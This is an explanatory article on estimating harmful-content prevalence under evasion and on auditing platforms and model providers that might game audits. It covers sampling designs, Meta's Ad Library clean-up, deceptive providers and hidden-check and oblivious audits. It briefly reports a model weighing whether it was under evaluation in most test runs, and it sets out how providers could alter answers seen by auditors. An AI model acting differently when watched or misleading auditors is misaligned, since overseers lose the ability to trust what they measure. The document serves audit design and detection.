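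The usual confidence interval does not reveal this blind spot. Suppose that in the running example, before any evasion, reviewers label 1,900 marked posts and 500 unmarked ones. About one unmarked post in a thousand breaks the rule, so about six samples in ten will contain no unmarked violations. In those samples, the unmarked posts add nothing to the estimate or its estimated standard error, and the analyst reports a prevalence of about 0.90%, plus or minus 0.06 points, when the truth is 1%. In the other four samples, each unmarked violation adds 0.19 points to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average across samples, but most samples give an estimate that is too low, with an interval that is far too narrow.

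In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared sampling methods on 142,404 real credit card transactions, of which 223 (about 0.16%) were fraudulent. They repeatedly sampled 2.5% of the transactions with each method and checked how often its 95% interval contained the true rate. The intervals contained it 92% of the time for two methods that sampled uniformly, but only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time for three that used a model's scores to choose transactions. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without any of these 39 frauds produced estimates that were too low and standard errors that were too small. Nobody had altered the transactions in response to the model, and evasion would increase the number of violations with very low scores.

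An analyst can avoid the false precision by calculating a separate limit for the low-scoring posts from the table above. In the example with 500 unmarked posts and no violations among them, the upper limit on prevalence would be about 1.5% instead of 0.96%.

### Dividing labels when writers can change the scores

Score-guided sampling often works with strata, which are groups of posts with similar scores. The analyst draws a random sample within each stratum, calculates the share of violations there, and averages the shares, weighted by the size of each stratum. Let W be a stratum's share of all posts, n its number of gold labels and p its violation rate. The variance of the estimate is

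$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}\;\approx\;\sum_h \frac{W_h}{n_h}\,(W_h\,p_h)$$

where the approximation holds for rare harms because 1 − p is close to 1.

The product W·p is the stratum's violations as a share of all posts, and these products add up to the overall prevalence. The variance is therefore the overall prevalence multiplied by an average of W/n, weighted by each stratum's share of the violations.

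Writers who can change their posts' scores can move violations from one stratum to another. The variance of the prevalence estimate is highest when all the violations are in the stratum with the largest W/n, where W is the stratum's share of posts and n is its number of labels. Proportional allocation gives a stratum with 10% of the posts 10% of the labels, so W/n is the same everywhere. Any other division of the same labels raises W/n in some stratum. Proportional allocation therefore has the smallest worst-case variance, which is about that of a plain random sample.

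Writers can bring about the worst case without knowing about the estimate. Anyone trying to get past moderation already wants a low score, and platforms usually sample low-scoring posts least.

Proportional allocation also follows from other starting points. *Screen Before You Add* (2026), a paper on ensembles of models, allows the values in each stratum to lie anywhere within a known range and finds the allocation with the smallest worst-case variance. That allocation is essentially proportional when the labels are 0 and 1, because their range is the same in every stratum. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that proportional allocation also minimizes a standard bound on the chance of a large error that doesn't require knowing the violation rates.

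An analyst who does know the rates can do better. According to *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016), Jerzy Neyman derived the allocation with the lowest variance in 1934. It makes the number of labels in a stratum proportional to

$$W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

In the running example, marked posts are about 3% of the collection, but Neyman's rule gives them 30% of the labels because their violation rate is 31%. The table compares Neyman allocation with proportional allocation and with a design that assigns most labels to marked posts, each using 2,400 gold labels.

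| Labels for marked and unmarked posts | Standard error before evasion | After evasion halves the TPR | If every violation evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size (about 70 and 2,330) | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Neyman's rule with the old rates (720 and 1,680) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Mostly marked posts (1,900 and 500) | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Neyman's rule nearly halves the standard error if the old rates hold, and raises it by less than a fifth if every violation evades the classifier. An analyst might reasonably accept that risk. The last design is worse than Neyman's rule in every column. It finds the most violations, but it measures the marked posts far more precisely than necessary and the unmarked ones poorly.

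Choi and colleagues tested ways of allocating labels on 8,000 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where GPT-5.5 was right 80.54% of the time. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits with 200 human labels. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman's rule. Equal allocation did badly because it used many labels on very small groups. Neyman's rule barely improved on proportional allocation, perhaps because wrong answers were fairly common. It can help much more when a harm is rare and the scores concentrate it in a small group.

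One study compared having people label a model's answers directly with using their labels to calibrate an LLM judge. Calibration needed fewer human labels for the same precision in only 6 of 56 combinations of judge and model on MMLU-Pro, and in none on a second benchmark, which included images.

Nobody knows the current violation rates in advance, so Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, suggest first labelling a small pilot sample in each stratum and then applying Neyman's rule to the rates found. They tested this on about 1.7 million news comments. A simple keyword filter removed a third of the toxic ones, and the task was to estimate what share of the remaining comments were toxic (4.1%). The best designs needed up to half as many labels as random sampling, and the worst were no better. Wei and colleagues stress that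 an inaccurate or unfair classifier can make the strata less useful but can't bias the estimate, because people supply the labels.

A pilot sample, like any small sample, can miss rare violations. Suppose evasion raises the violation rate among low-scoring posts from 0.1% to 0.5%. A pilot of 100 such posts would still find no violations about 60% of the time. Wei and colleagues add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless post to each stratum's pilot results, so that a stratum with no observed violations still gets some labels.

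### How much to rely on the scores

An analyst can use the scores and still limit the damage from evasion by reserving some of the labels for uniform sampling. If a share τ of the labels goes to posts chosen uniformly, every post has at least τ times the chance of selection it would have in a plain random sample. The variance of the inverse-probability estimate is then at most 1/τ times that of the plain sample, no matter which posts are violations. If half the labels are reserved, the standard error is at most about 41% larger than the plain sample's.

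Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mix from the data. They combine the two estimators described above, so each item's prediction gets a correction weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. The variance depends on the average of

$$\frac{(Y-f(X))^2}{\pi(X)}$$

This quantity is very large for an item with a large prediction error and a small chance of selection. A disguised violation has both, because the classifier gives it a very low probability of being harmful.

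Their method estimates how large the prediction errors are for different kinds of item. It then picks the mix of uniform and score-guided sampling with the smallest worst-case variance, allowing for those estimates to be wrong by up to a set amount. They tested it on a Pew post-election survey, using a model deliberately trained on little data. Sampling the people about whom the model was least certain gave a less precise estimate of a candidate's approval than uniform sampling did, while the method's mix was more precise than both.

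The analyst has to decide how wrong the error estimates could be. Li and colleagues suggest doing this by cross-validation, which tests different settings on the available data. But writers who adapt later could cause larger errors than any in that data. Drawing a fixed minimum share of the sample uniformly at random still limits the variance in that case.

A confidence interval can be inaccurate even when the variance is limited. The three score-guided methods in the credit card experiment all included a 50% uniform component, but their intervals were still inaccurate. With so few frauds in each sample, the estimates were too skewed for an interval based on the normal distribution. The analyst needs either enough labels to find at least several violations among the low-scoring items, or an interval designed for small counts.

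*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library for evaluating generative AI that offers proportional allocation, Neyman's rule and score-guided sampling. Choosing among them is easy, but the software can't determine whether someone will respond to the scores.

### Pinterest's daily estimates

Pinterest runs a system of this kind every day. Dobi and colleagues give each item the sampling weight

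$$w_j=C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\varepsilon)$$

where C is the item's views that day and s is a risk score from the company's enforcement models. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and scores affect the weight. The constant ε is a floor, which gives an item with views some chance of selection even if its score is close to zero. The probability of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The estimate then divides by that probability, π:

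$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_{i\in S} C_iY_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in S} C_i/\pi_i}$$

The numerator estimates the day's violating views and the denominator estimates all views, up to the same constant.

Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day, depending on the policy. Using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone. According to Dobi and colleagues, the system can usually detect a change of 5 to 6.5% in a policy's average prevalence from one week to the next. If the scores become less accurate, the reweighting keeps the sampling unbiased, but the interval tends to widen.

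How much the confidence interval widens depends on the floor, ε. When violations are rare and both exponents are 1, an item's contribution to the variance, relative to sampling by views alone, is roughly the average of s + ε over all views divided by the item's own s + ε. If the average score is 0.2, this ratio is roughly (0.2 + ε)/(s + ε).

| Floor | Relative variance if violating items score 0.8 | Relative variance if they score 0.01 |
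|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 0.25 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.7 |

A floor of 0.1 gives up little of the benefit and prevents most of the harm. Dobi and colleagues' published simulation used a floor of one millionth. Its violating items had an average score of 0.8 and rarely scored near zero, so the simulation shows how much using the scores can help but doesn't test evasion.

A single violation with a low score can also dominate a day's estimate because its weight is large. Pinterest's dashboards report an effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted items that would be about as informative. The company keeps the sampled items so staff can check whether a jump came from one heavily weighted item. When it updates the risk scores, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that their estimates agree within sampling error.

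The labels come from a language model, however, so the sampling protects only against errors in the risk scores. The weighted estimate isn't corrected for the labeller's mistakes. If true prevalence is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless views as harmful, the estimate will be close to 0.2%. Sampling high-risk items more heavily doesn't reduce this error, because the reweighting restores the harmless items to their full share.

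Dobi and colleagues describe an optional correction, the adjusted count, which uses a TPR and FPR from a validation set collected over the same period. Pinterest leaves it out of the core metric for simplicity, but monitors the two error rates over time. On gold sets, the labeller's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy. That is reassuring for individual decisions, but gold sets contain far more violations than the platform does, so accuracy on them can't show whether the FPR is small enough for a prevalence near 0.1%. Dobi and colleagues also report that in many policy areas, day-to-day changes come more from labelling quality and shifts in topic than from sampling error. Collecting more labels from the same model would not improve labelling quality.

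Pinterest already sends a random subsample of each day's items to human reviewers. If it recorded each item's probability of being sent, it could use the reviewers' labels to correct for the language model's errors with prediction-powered inference. The correction would stay valid even if content changed in ways that caused the model to make new mistakes, though it might be noisy for the rarest harms.

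### When content fools the reviewers

A probability sample with human labels estimates how often reviewers would mark a post as violating. This equals the prevalence only if the reviewers are right. Suppose 1% of posts break a rule, half of these are disguised, and reviewers miss half of the disguised ones. The estimate will be 0.75%, however many posts they read. False alarms can cause a larger error. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless posts, they add about half a percentage point to the estimate.

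Asking several reviewers to vote helps only if they make different mistakes. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 items with a true prevalence of about 43%. Two reviewers labelled a random tenth of the items, and some items were hard for both. Treating the reviewers' combined verdict as the truth produced 95% intervals that contained the true prevalence only 57% of the time in a scenario meant to be realistic, and 43% of the time in a harder one.

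Chew and Williams propose sending a random part of the reviewed items to an expert. This repeats the logic of prediction-powered inference one level up, with the reviewers in the place of the classifier. For each reviewed item, the analyst calculates

$$\hat M=\hat\mu+\frac{V}{\rho}\,(A-\hat\mu)$$

Here μ̂ is a prediction of the expert's label from the reviewers' labels and other data, ρ is the item's chance of going to the expert, V is 1 if it went and 0 otherwise, and A is the expert's label. A second correction of the same form extends the result from the reviewed items to the whole collection. In the realistic scenario, where experts saw about a quarter of the reviewed items, the intervals contained the true prevalence 95% of the time. Estimating from the expert labels alone was also valid, but its typical error was 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.7.

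It makes sense to send experts mostly the items on which reviewers disagree, but Chew and Williams also require a minimum chance of expert review for items on which they agree, because a well-disguised violation may fool both reviewers. Without this minimum, the data would contain no information about mistakes that the reviewers share. The minimum serves the same purpose for human labels as Pinterest's ε does for risk scores.

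They also tested the method on 116,000 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled for personal attacks, estimating how attacks varied with whether the writer was logged in. Treating the crowdworkers' labels as correct gave strongly biased estimates whose intervals never contained the target value, while the corrected method had almost no bias. The target value came from a separate panel of crowdworkers, so the test can't reveal mistakes that both panels made.

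Any bias in the experts' labels also biases the estimate. If the content fools the experts too, a larger sample won't correct this, and the analyst needs better evidence about each item. For an advertisement, a reviewer could follow the link or check complaints from buyers. Such reviews cost more, so it makes sense to reserve them for a small random subset.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows that several imperfect labels can replace gold labels even if the labellers share a source of error, as long as the analyst has recorded that source. This condition is unlikely to hold for disguised posts, because the analyst usually doesn't know which posts are disguised.

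An analyst who can't make the labels accurate can still bound their error rates, as with the classifier in the previous section. If reviewers mark 0.8% of posts and catch at least 80% of violations, the prevalence is at most 1%, apart from sampling error. A minimum TPR is usually easier to defend for a careful reviewer than for an automated filter that writers can test thousands of times, but it still needs evidence, such as cases where a later investigation revealed the truth.

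### When the published figure changes behavior

Publishing a prevalence estimate can change the prevalence found in the next one. A platform may hire moderators or tighten its filters after a high estimate, or move staff elsewhere after a low one. Researchers call this kind of feedback performativity, as in performative prediction.

Suppose a platform responds to its published figure so that next month's prevalence is

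$$p_{t+1}=1.5\%-0.5\,\hat p_t$$

The process is stable at 1%, because a published figure of 1% leads to a prevalence of 1% the next month. If the platform publishes 1.2% because of sampling error, it reacts too strongly, and the next month's prevalence is 0.9%. A fresh random sample will measure that 0.9% correctly, so the ordinary confidence interval remains valid for the month of the sample.

A nominal 95% interval based on sampling error alone is too narrow for the stable level, because errors in earlier estimates have moved the prevalence itself. In this example, the monthly estimates eventually scatter around 1% with a standard error about 15% larger than sampling alone would produce, so the interval contains the stable level about 91% of the time. If the coefficient were −0.9 instead of −0.5, with the constant adjusted to keep the same stable level, the standard error would be 2.3 times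 what sampling alone would produce, and the interval would contain that level only about 61% of the time.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) develops the general theory, building on a paper with the same main title by Li, Li and colleagues (2025). Gao, Wen and colleagues consider a model or policy that someone repeatedly re-estimates and redeploys. They split each round's error into new sampling error and the effect of the previous round's error on the data, and derive confidence regions that account for both. They ran experiments on artificial data, a partly simulated study of an educational program, and a system that learns which language model should answer each question. Ordinary confidence regions often missed the stable value, although their coverage of the narrower quantity they were designed for was close to the intended level. Both papers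 also extend prediction-powered inference to this setting.

To calculate the wider regions, the analyst has to know how strongly the data respond to what is deployed. Both papers estimate this by trying slightly different policies. Li, Li and colleagues give the example of a company that charges slightly different prices in different local markets. A platform could similarly vary its enforcement rules between regions, but it could hardly publish a different prevalence figure in each.

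The theory also assumes that a small change in the deployed policy causes only a small change in the data. Evasion may break this assumption, since a new way of disguising posts can spread quickly once a few writers find it. The monthly estimates don't depend on the assumption, so a platform can still track prevalence by drawing and labelling a new sample each month, even if it can't predict where prevalence will settle.

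## What if the audited party can predict the audit?

If a company knows which items an auditor will examine, it can clean up those items and leave the rest alone. The auditor will then correctly calculate the prevalence of harmful content in the examined items, but those items will differ from what users see.

### Scam ads in Meta's Ad Library

Meta's Ad Library lets anyone search Facebook and Instagram ads by keyword. In 2024, a large number of ads featuring fake investments and invented celebrity endorsements upset Japanese regulators. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, according to internal documents described by Reuters in December 2025 (article republished by Carrier Management).

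Meta's staff realized that the regulators were searching the library as a "simple test" of how well the company tackled scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The documents describe this as managing "prevalence perception" and say that staff wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and they found none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then compiled lists of keywords that regulators in other countries were likely to search.

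Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said there was nothing misleading about this, because the company also removes the ads from its platforms. He added that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

### Why correct deletions can still mislead

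Suppose a platform carries a million ads, 20,000 of which are scams. The regulators' usual searches return 5,000 ads, including 1,000 scams. The company then removes 1,000 scams, either from across the whole platform or only from those search results.

| | Scam ads on the platform | Scam ads in the known searches |
|---|---|---|
| Before any removal | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| After removing 1,000 scams chosen at random | 19,000 | about 950 |
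| After removing the 1,000 scams in the known searches | 19,000 | 0 |

In both cases, every deletion is correct and prevalence falls from 2% to 1.9%. But prevalence estimated from the searches falls by 5% in the first case and 100% in the second. The searches return only 0.5% of all ads, so removing every scam from their results barely changes the overall prevalence.

The searches were never a probability sample, because an ad that no search returns has no chance of selection. They could still serve as a rough indicator as long as the number of scams they returned rose and fell with the number they missed. Before the clean-up, a regulator who somehow knew that the searches caught one scam in 20 could have estimated the total by multiplying the count by 20, but after the clean-up the same calculation gives zero.

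Meta also changed the library so that searches show only active ads by default, which leaves out those the company has already blocked. If a search used to return 300 ads, including 60 blocked scams and 12 active ones, it would now return 240 ads with 12 scams. The share of scams would fall from 24% to 5% even though nothing on the platform had changed. Active ads are the right population for measuring current prevalence, but a regulator can't compare the new figure with the old one.

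Another change made Meta's systems recheck every ad that appeared in a new search, even if Meta had not predicted the keywords. When a regulator repeats a search, the ads from the first search have already had an extra check that other ads have not had.

A measurement can also be accurate for the audited population but misleading about everyone else. According to the documents, Meta's tests showed that verifying advertisers cut scam ads immediately, by as much as 29%, in places that required it, such as Taiwan. But Meta's systems then showed the blocked advertisers' ads more often to users in other countries. A random sample of ad views in Taiwan would have recorded the fall there but missed the rise elsewhere.

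The European Union is also investigating Meta's handling of scam ads. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, Meta did not properly assess the risk from these ads or do enough to reduce it. The finding doesn't mention the Ad Library searches. It is not final, and Meta can still reply. The company says it "firmly" rejects the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

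The Commission counted millions of deceptive ads with billions of impressions in the EU, while Meta pointed to the 159 million ads it had taken down in the past year. Neither figure measures prevalence, because the Commission's has no total number of impressions to compare it with and Meta's leaves out the scams that Meta missed.

### What the auditor has to know

A company that runs a model can mislead an auditor without deleting anything, by giving the auditor different answers than it gives users. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies this problem for fairness audits, which compare how often a model gives a positive answer for two groups of people. A prevalence estimate based on the company's answers is vulnerable in the same way, because it also depends on the share of positive answers.

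The auditor has to check whether the company's answers meet the required standard and whether they are its real answers. For the second check, the auditor needs some independent idea of what honest answers would look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues represent this knowledge as the set of models that the auditor would find plausible. They prove that the set offers no protection if the company knows it, because the company can then choose answers that are both plausible and compliant. A public collection of labelled posts fails for this reason, since the company can match the public labels wherever the auditor will compare them and alter its answers to other posts.

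Private labels are better, but the auditor has to allow for honest mistakes. Suppose an auditor sends a company 10,000 posts to classify and secretly has gold labels for 1,000 of them. An honest classifier gets 3% of posts wrong, and the auditor accuses the company of manipulation only if the error rate exceeds 5%. If 1% of the posts break a rule, the company can call every one of them harmless and report a prevalence of zero. Its error rate rises to 4% at most, so it passes. Labelling more posts doesn't help the auditor, because the company still alters the labels of only 1% of them.

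Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found a similar limit in experiments with photographs of celebrities and US employment data. Companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the researchers gave the auditor up to 5,000 labelled items, the gap a company could hide shrank to zero in the smile-recognition task, because honest models were about equally accurate and the auditor could set a strict threshold. In the other three settings, the company could still hide part of the gap.

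A company could also answer honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines a framework in which the changed model must give the same answers to the audit's questions but can answer any others differently. An audit is "manipulation-proof" if no such change could alter the measured quantity by more than a small amount.

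Suppose an auditor tests a model on 1,000 of 100,000 possible requests and gets ten harmful responses. If the company can then freely change its responses to the other 99,000, the prevalence after the audit could be anything from 0.01% to 99.01%. Godinot and colleagues prove that when a model is flexible enough to fit any set of responses, no way of choosing the requests gives a stronger guarantee than random sampling. They argue that regulators need more than query access. Without it, the auditor can at least repeat the audit with new requests.

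A model itself may sometimes react to an audit. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Hidden check items

An auditor can detect altered answers by including some items for which the honest answer is already known. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the chance that at least one of these checks exposes a manipulation as

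$$1-\left(1-q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

Here n is the number of items in the audit, m is the number of answers the company alters, k is the number of hidden checks, and q is the chance that the company fails to recognize a check. If the company alters 6.25% of its answers and each check has an 80% chance of going unrecognized, then each check has a 5% chance of exposing the manipulation. With 20 checks, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The auditor would need 59 checks to raise that chance to 95%.

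The formula assumes that the company recognizes or misses each check independently. But checks from the same source may share a feature that reveals them as checks. If there is an 80% chance that the company recognizes none of them and a 20% chance that it recognizes them all, the detection rate with 20 checks is 58%, and adding more checks cannot raise it above 80%.

The known answer should be the one the system gives ordinary users, even if it is wrong. If the auditor used correct labels instead, an honest classifier that gets 5% of items wrong would disagree with at least one of 20 labels 64% of the time, which is as often as the audit would expose the manipulation in the example. Godinot and colleagues suggest collecting known answers through crowdsourced labels or the company's public interface. The public interface avoids this problem if the system always gives the same answer to the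 same input. A chat model's responses vary, so the auditor could save a response received through an ordinary account and check that the company's records contain the same text.

Random checks work poorly for rare harms, because a company has to alter very few answers to hide them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are harmful and the company reports half of them as harmless. It has altered its answers for only 0.5% of the items, so 20 random checks would catch an altered answer less than 10% of the time, even if the company recognized none of the checks.

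The auditor can do much better by using items known to be harmful as checks. If the company alters half of the harmful items at random, there is a 97% chance that it alters at least one of five such checks. The checks have to look like the other harmful items, and the auditor should leave them out of the prevalence estimate. Counting them would raise an estimate of 1% to about 1.05% if five were added to 10,000 items.

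### Hiding which items are in the sample

The company can't alter only the sampled items if it doesn't know which ones they are. Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the company gives many more answers than the auditor will read.

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large collection of items.
2. The company records its answer to each item and gives the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from all the answers. If the company changes an answer later, the records will no longer match the digest.
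3. The auditor chooses a random sample and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones.

The last step uses private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request, which the company's server combines with the whole database but cannot read. Only the auditor can decrypt the result. A request took about 3.6 seconds with a database of 8 gibibytes, the largest that Godinot and colleagues report. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters if the rest are confidential.

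They calculated how often 20 checks would expose a company that wanted to hide half the gap between two groups, assuming each check had an 80% chance of going unrecognized. The table shows three of their seven comparisons.

| Data and groups compared | Answers altered when the company knows the sample | Answers altered when the sample is hidden | Detection when the company knows the sample | Detection when the sample is hidden |
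|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk scores, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 37% | 60% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 9% | 17% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The number of altered answers roughly quadruples, but detection depends on the share that the company alters, which only doubles. The share doubles because the company is assumed to be cautious. When the sample is hidden, the calculation assumes that the company removes the entire gap instead of half of it, because a random sample might show a larger gap than the full collection. A company willing to take a 50% chance of failing the fairness test could still remove only half. It would then alter about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the hidden checks would be no more likely to expose it.

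Hiding the sample protects a prevalence estimate mainly by making cheating more work for a dishonest company. Suppose 1% of ten million posts break a rule and the company wants to report half that. If it knows that the auditor will read a particular 10,000 posts, its staff can read them first and disguise 50 of the 100 violations. If it doesn't know the sample, it has to disguise about 50,000 violations. It can't read ten million posts, so it has to find the violations with a classifier, and any that the classifier misses will stay in the records for the auditor to find.

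The protection also depends on how the two sides choose the collection. Godinot and colleagues let the company propose it and the auditor change it. If the collection leaves out a kind of content that often breaks the rules, the prevalence estimate will be too low even if the sample is perfectly hidden. They also note that the company knows the full collection and can still alter answers throughout it.

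### Records fixed in advance

An auditor who wants to know what users have already seen can examine records instead of asking for new answers. The company could log every view or response and give the auditor a digest of the log at the end of each day. The auditor would choose which records to inspect only after receiving the digest, when the company could no longer alter them without the auditor noticing.

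A digest doesn't show whether the log was complete when the company made it. To test that, the auditor could ask volunteers to save what they see, then check whether those items are in the log. If 300 randomly chosen views are all there, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of views are missing. That is little help if the company reports a prevalence of 0.1%, because a missing 1% could all be harmful.

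The auditor would learn more from 300 harmful views. If they were a random sample of all harmful views and every one was in the log, at most about 1% of harmful views would be missing, and a reported prevalence of 0.1% could be too low by only about 0.001 percentage points. Volunteers might need a long time to collect that many, and the company must not be able to recognize their accounts.

### Audits without warning

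Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit. A regulator might still be able to announce a period but not the exact days. Suppose extra moderators reduce a platform's prevalence from 1% to 0.2%, and the platform brings them in on 30 of the 90 days in a quarter. If the regulator announces the audit days, the platform can bring in the moderators on those days, and the estimate will be 0.2%. If the regulator chooses days at random and keeps them secret, the estimate will average 0.73%, which is the true prevalence over the quarter if traffic is the same every day.

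Choosing audit days at random removes the bias, but an estimate from only a few days can be imprecise. An auditor who examined only one day would get either 1% or 0.2%. If the daily logs were already fixed, the regulator could instead wait until the quarter ended and choose records from all of it.

Outsiders could also collect content themselves instead of asking for the company's records. This makes it harder for the company to prepare, but the sample may not represent what users see, because feeds are personalized. A test account that follows nobody may see a very different mix of posts from a typical user. Access is another obstacle. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports a preliminary finding that neither company had given researchers adequate access to public data.

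### Can a method be both secret and reproducible?

If an estimate depends on a classifier, keeping the classifier secret makes it harder for writers to adapt to it. A platform might use one classifier for moderation and reserve another for measurement only. Writers can learn what the moderation classifier catches by seeing which posts disappear, but they get no such feedback from the measurement classifier.

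A held-out classifier is still vulnerable if it makes the same mistakes as the moderation classifier. In the running example, where prevalence is 1%, evasion lowers the moderation classifier's TPR from 0.90 to 0.45 and the adjusted count to 0.49%. Suppose the held-out classifier starts with the same error rates and misses a third of the newly disguised posts. Its TPR falls to 0.75 and its adjusted count to 0.83%, which is much closer to the truth but still too low. The analyst would also see the gap between the two counts grow, a sign that something had changed.

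A platform could replace the measuring classifier regularly, so that writers have less time to learn its weaknesses. But it would have to estimate the error rates of each new classifier. With 10,000 random gold labels, the adjusted count in the running example has a 95% interval of about ±0.32 percentage points. If the platform calibrates the old and new classifiers on separate sets of that size, the interval for the difference between their counts is about ±0.45 points. A jump from 1% to 1.4% could therefore come entirely from the replacement. The platform could measure how much of the jump the replacement caused by running both classifiers on the same posts for a while.

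Secrecy also gives the platform more room to choose a convenient result. If it calibrated five equally good classifiers on separate sets of 10,000 labels and reported the lowest of the five counts, its estimate would be about 0.19 points too low on average. An outsider who saw only the final figure couldn't tell that there had been four others.

The platform can prevent this by giving an auditor a digest of the classifier, its threshold and its calibration data before the measurement period begins. An auditor with access to the posts can rerun the classifier after the period ends and check that the platform did not swap it. Publishing a retired classifier would let more people check the count, but it could also help writers evade its successor if the two are similar. Letting several independent auditors inspect the retired classifier confidentially may be safer.

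The platform can publish its definition of a violation, the population, the sampling rule, the number of labels and the formula for the estimate without revealing which posts reviewers will read. The random numbers that select those posts must stay unpredictable only until the logs are fixed. If they come from a lottery-style public draw held afterward, anyone with the list of record numbers can repeat the selection.

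## What do published prevalence figures let a reader check?

To check a published prevalence figure, a reader needs to know how the company chose the items, who labelled them and how often the labels were wrong. Meta and YouTube publish some of this, and European law now requires large platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy.

### Meta's prevalence and precision

Meta reports prevalence by views, separately for each policy. Facebook explained in 2019 that people may see violating content because nobody has detected it yet, it is waiting for review, the company wrongly left it up, or nobody ever detects it. The published figure combines all four, so a reader can't tell slow removal from a failure to detect the content.

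Meta gives a reason for each large change:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07% (Q3 2025) | 0.09–0.11% (Q4 2025) | Reviewer training and workflow |
| Adult nudity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) | Real-world events |

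These explanations are plausible, but the ranges alone can't confirm them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) had already attributed several earlier increases largely to reviewer training. Meta could show how much of a rise came from training by having reviewers label one sample under both the old and new procedures and publishing both results.

The fall in nudity on Facebook is harder to interpret, because Meta published it in the first report due to use the AI measurement tools it had announced in March. Meta doesn't state in the overview how many of the labels came from AI, or whether the models that enforce the rules are related to those that measure prevalence. Suppose 105 of every 100,000 views are violating and a new enforcement model removes 30 of them. If the measuring model tends to miss the same kinds of content as the enforcement model, and so misses 20 of the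 remaining 75, measured prevalence will fall by 48% when true prevalence has fallen by 29%. There is no sign that this happened at Meta, but a reader can't rule it out.

Meta's enforcement precision for the third quarter of 2025 was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026 it averaged 91% on Facebook and around 92% on Instagram. Reviewers label a sample of the content that Meta acted on. Two people may review an item, with a third to settle any disagreement.

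Meta measures precision over pieces of content and prevalence over views, so a reader can't combine the two to work out what share of violations Meta catches.

The "proactive rate" is the share of removed content that a platform's systems found before any user reported it. It can easily be mistaken for the share of all harmful content that the platform catches. In 2021 Facebook reported a proactive rate of over 97% for hate speech, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. The company acknowledged that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". According to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, leaked documents showed that Facebook's own researchers estimated it acted on only 3 to 5% of hate speech. Facebook disputed the criticism and pointed to its prevalence figures. The two numbers are compatible. If a platform has 10,000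 hateful posts and removes 400, of which its systems found 388 first, its proactive rate is 97%, but it has caught only 4% of the hateful posts.

The accounting firm EY audited Meta's enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that the metrics were fairly stated under specified criteria. Its opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). This is evidence that Meta calculated the figures as it said it did, but reviewers can miss disguised violations even when a company follows its criteria exactly.

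### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube publishes a single rate across most of its policies, so that rate isn't comparable with Meta's figure for any one policy. Social Media Today reported that YouTube put the rate at 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020. Three years earlier it was 0.63–0.72%, according to the NZ Herald.

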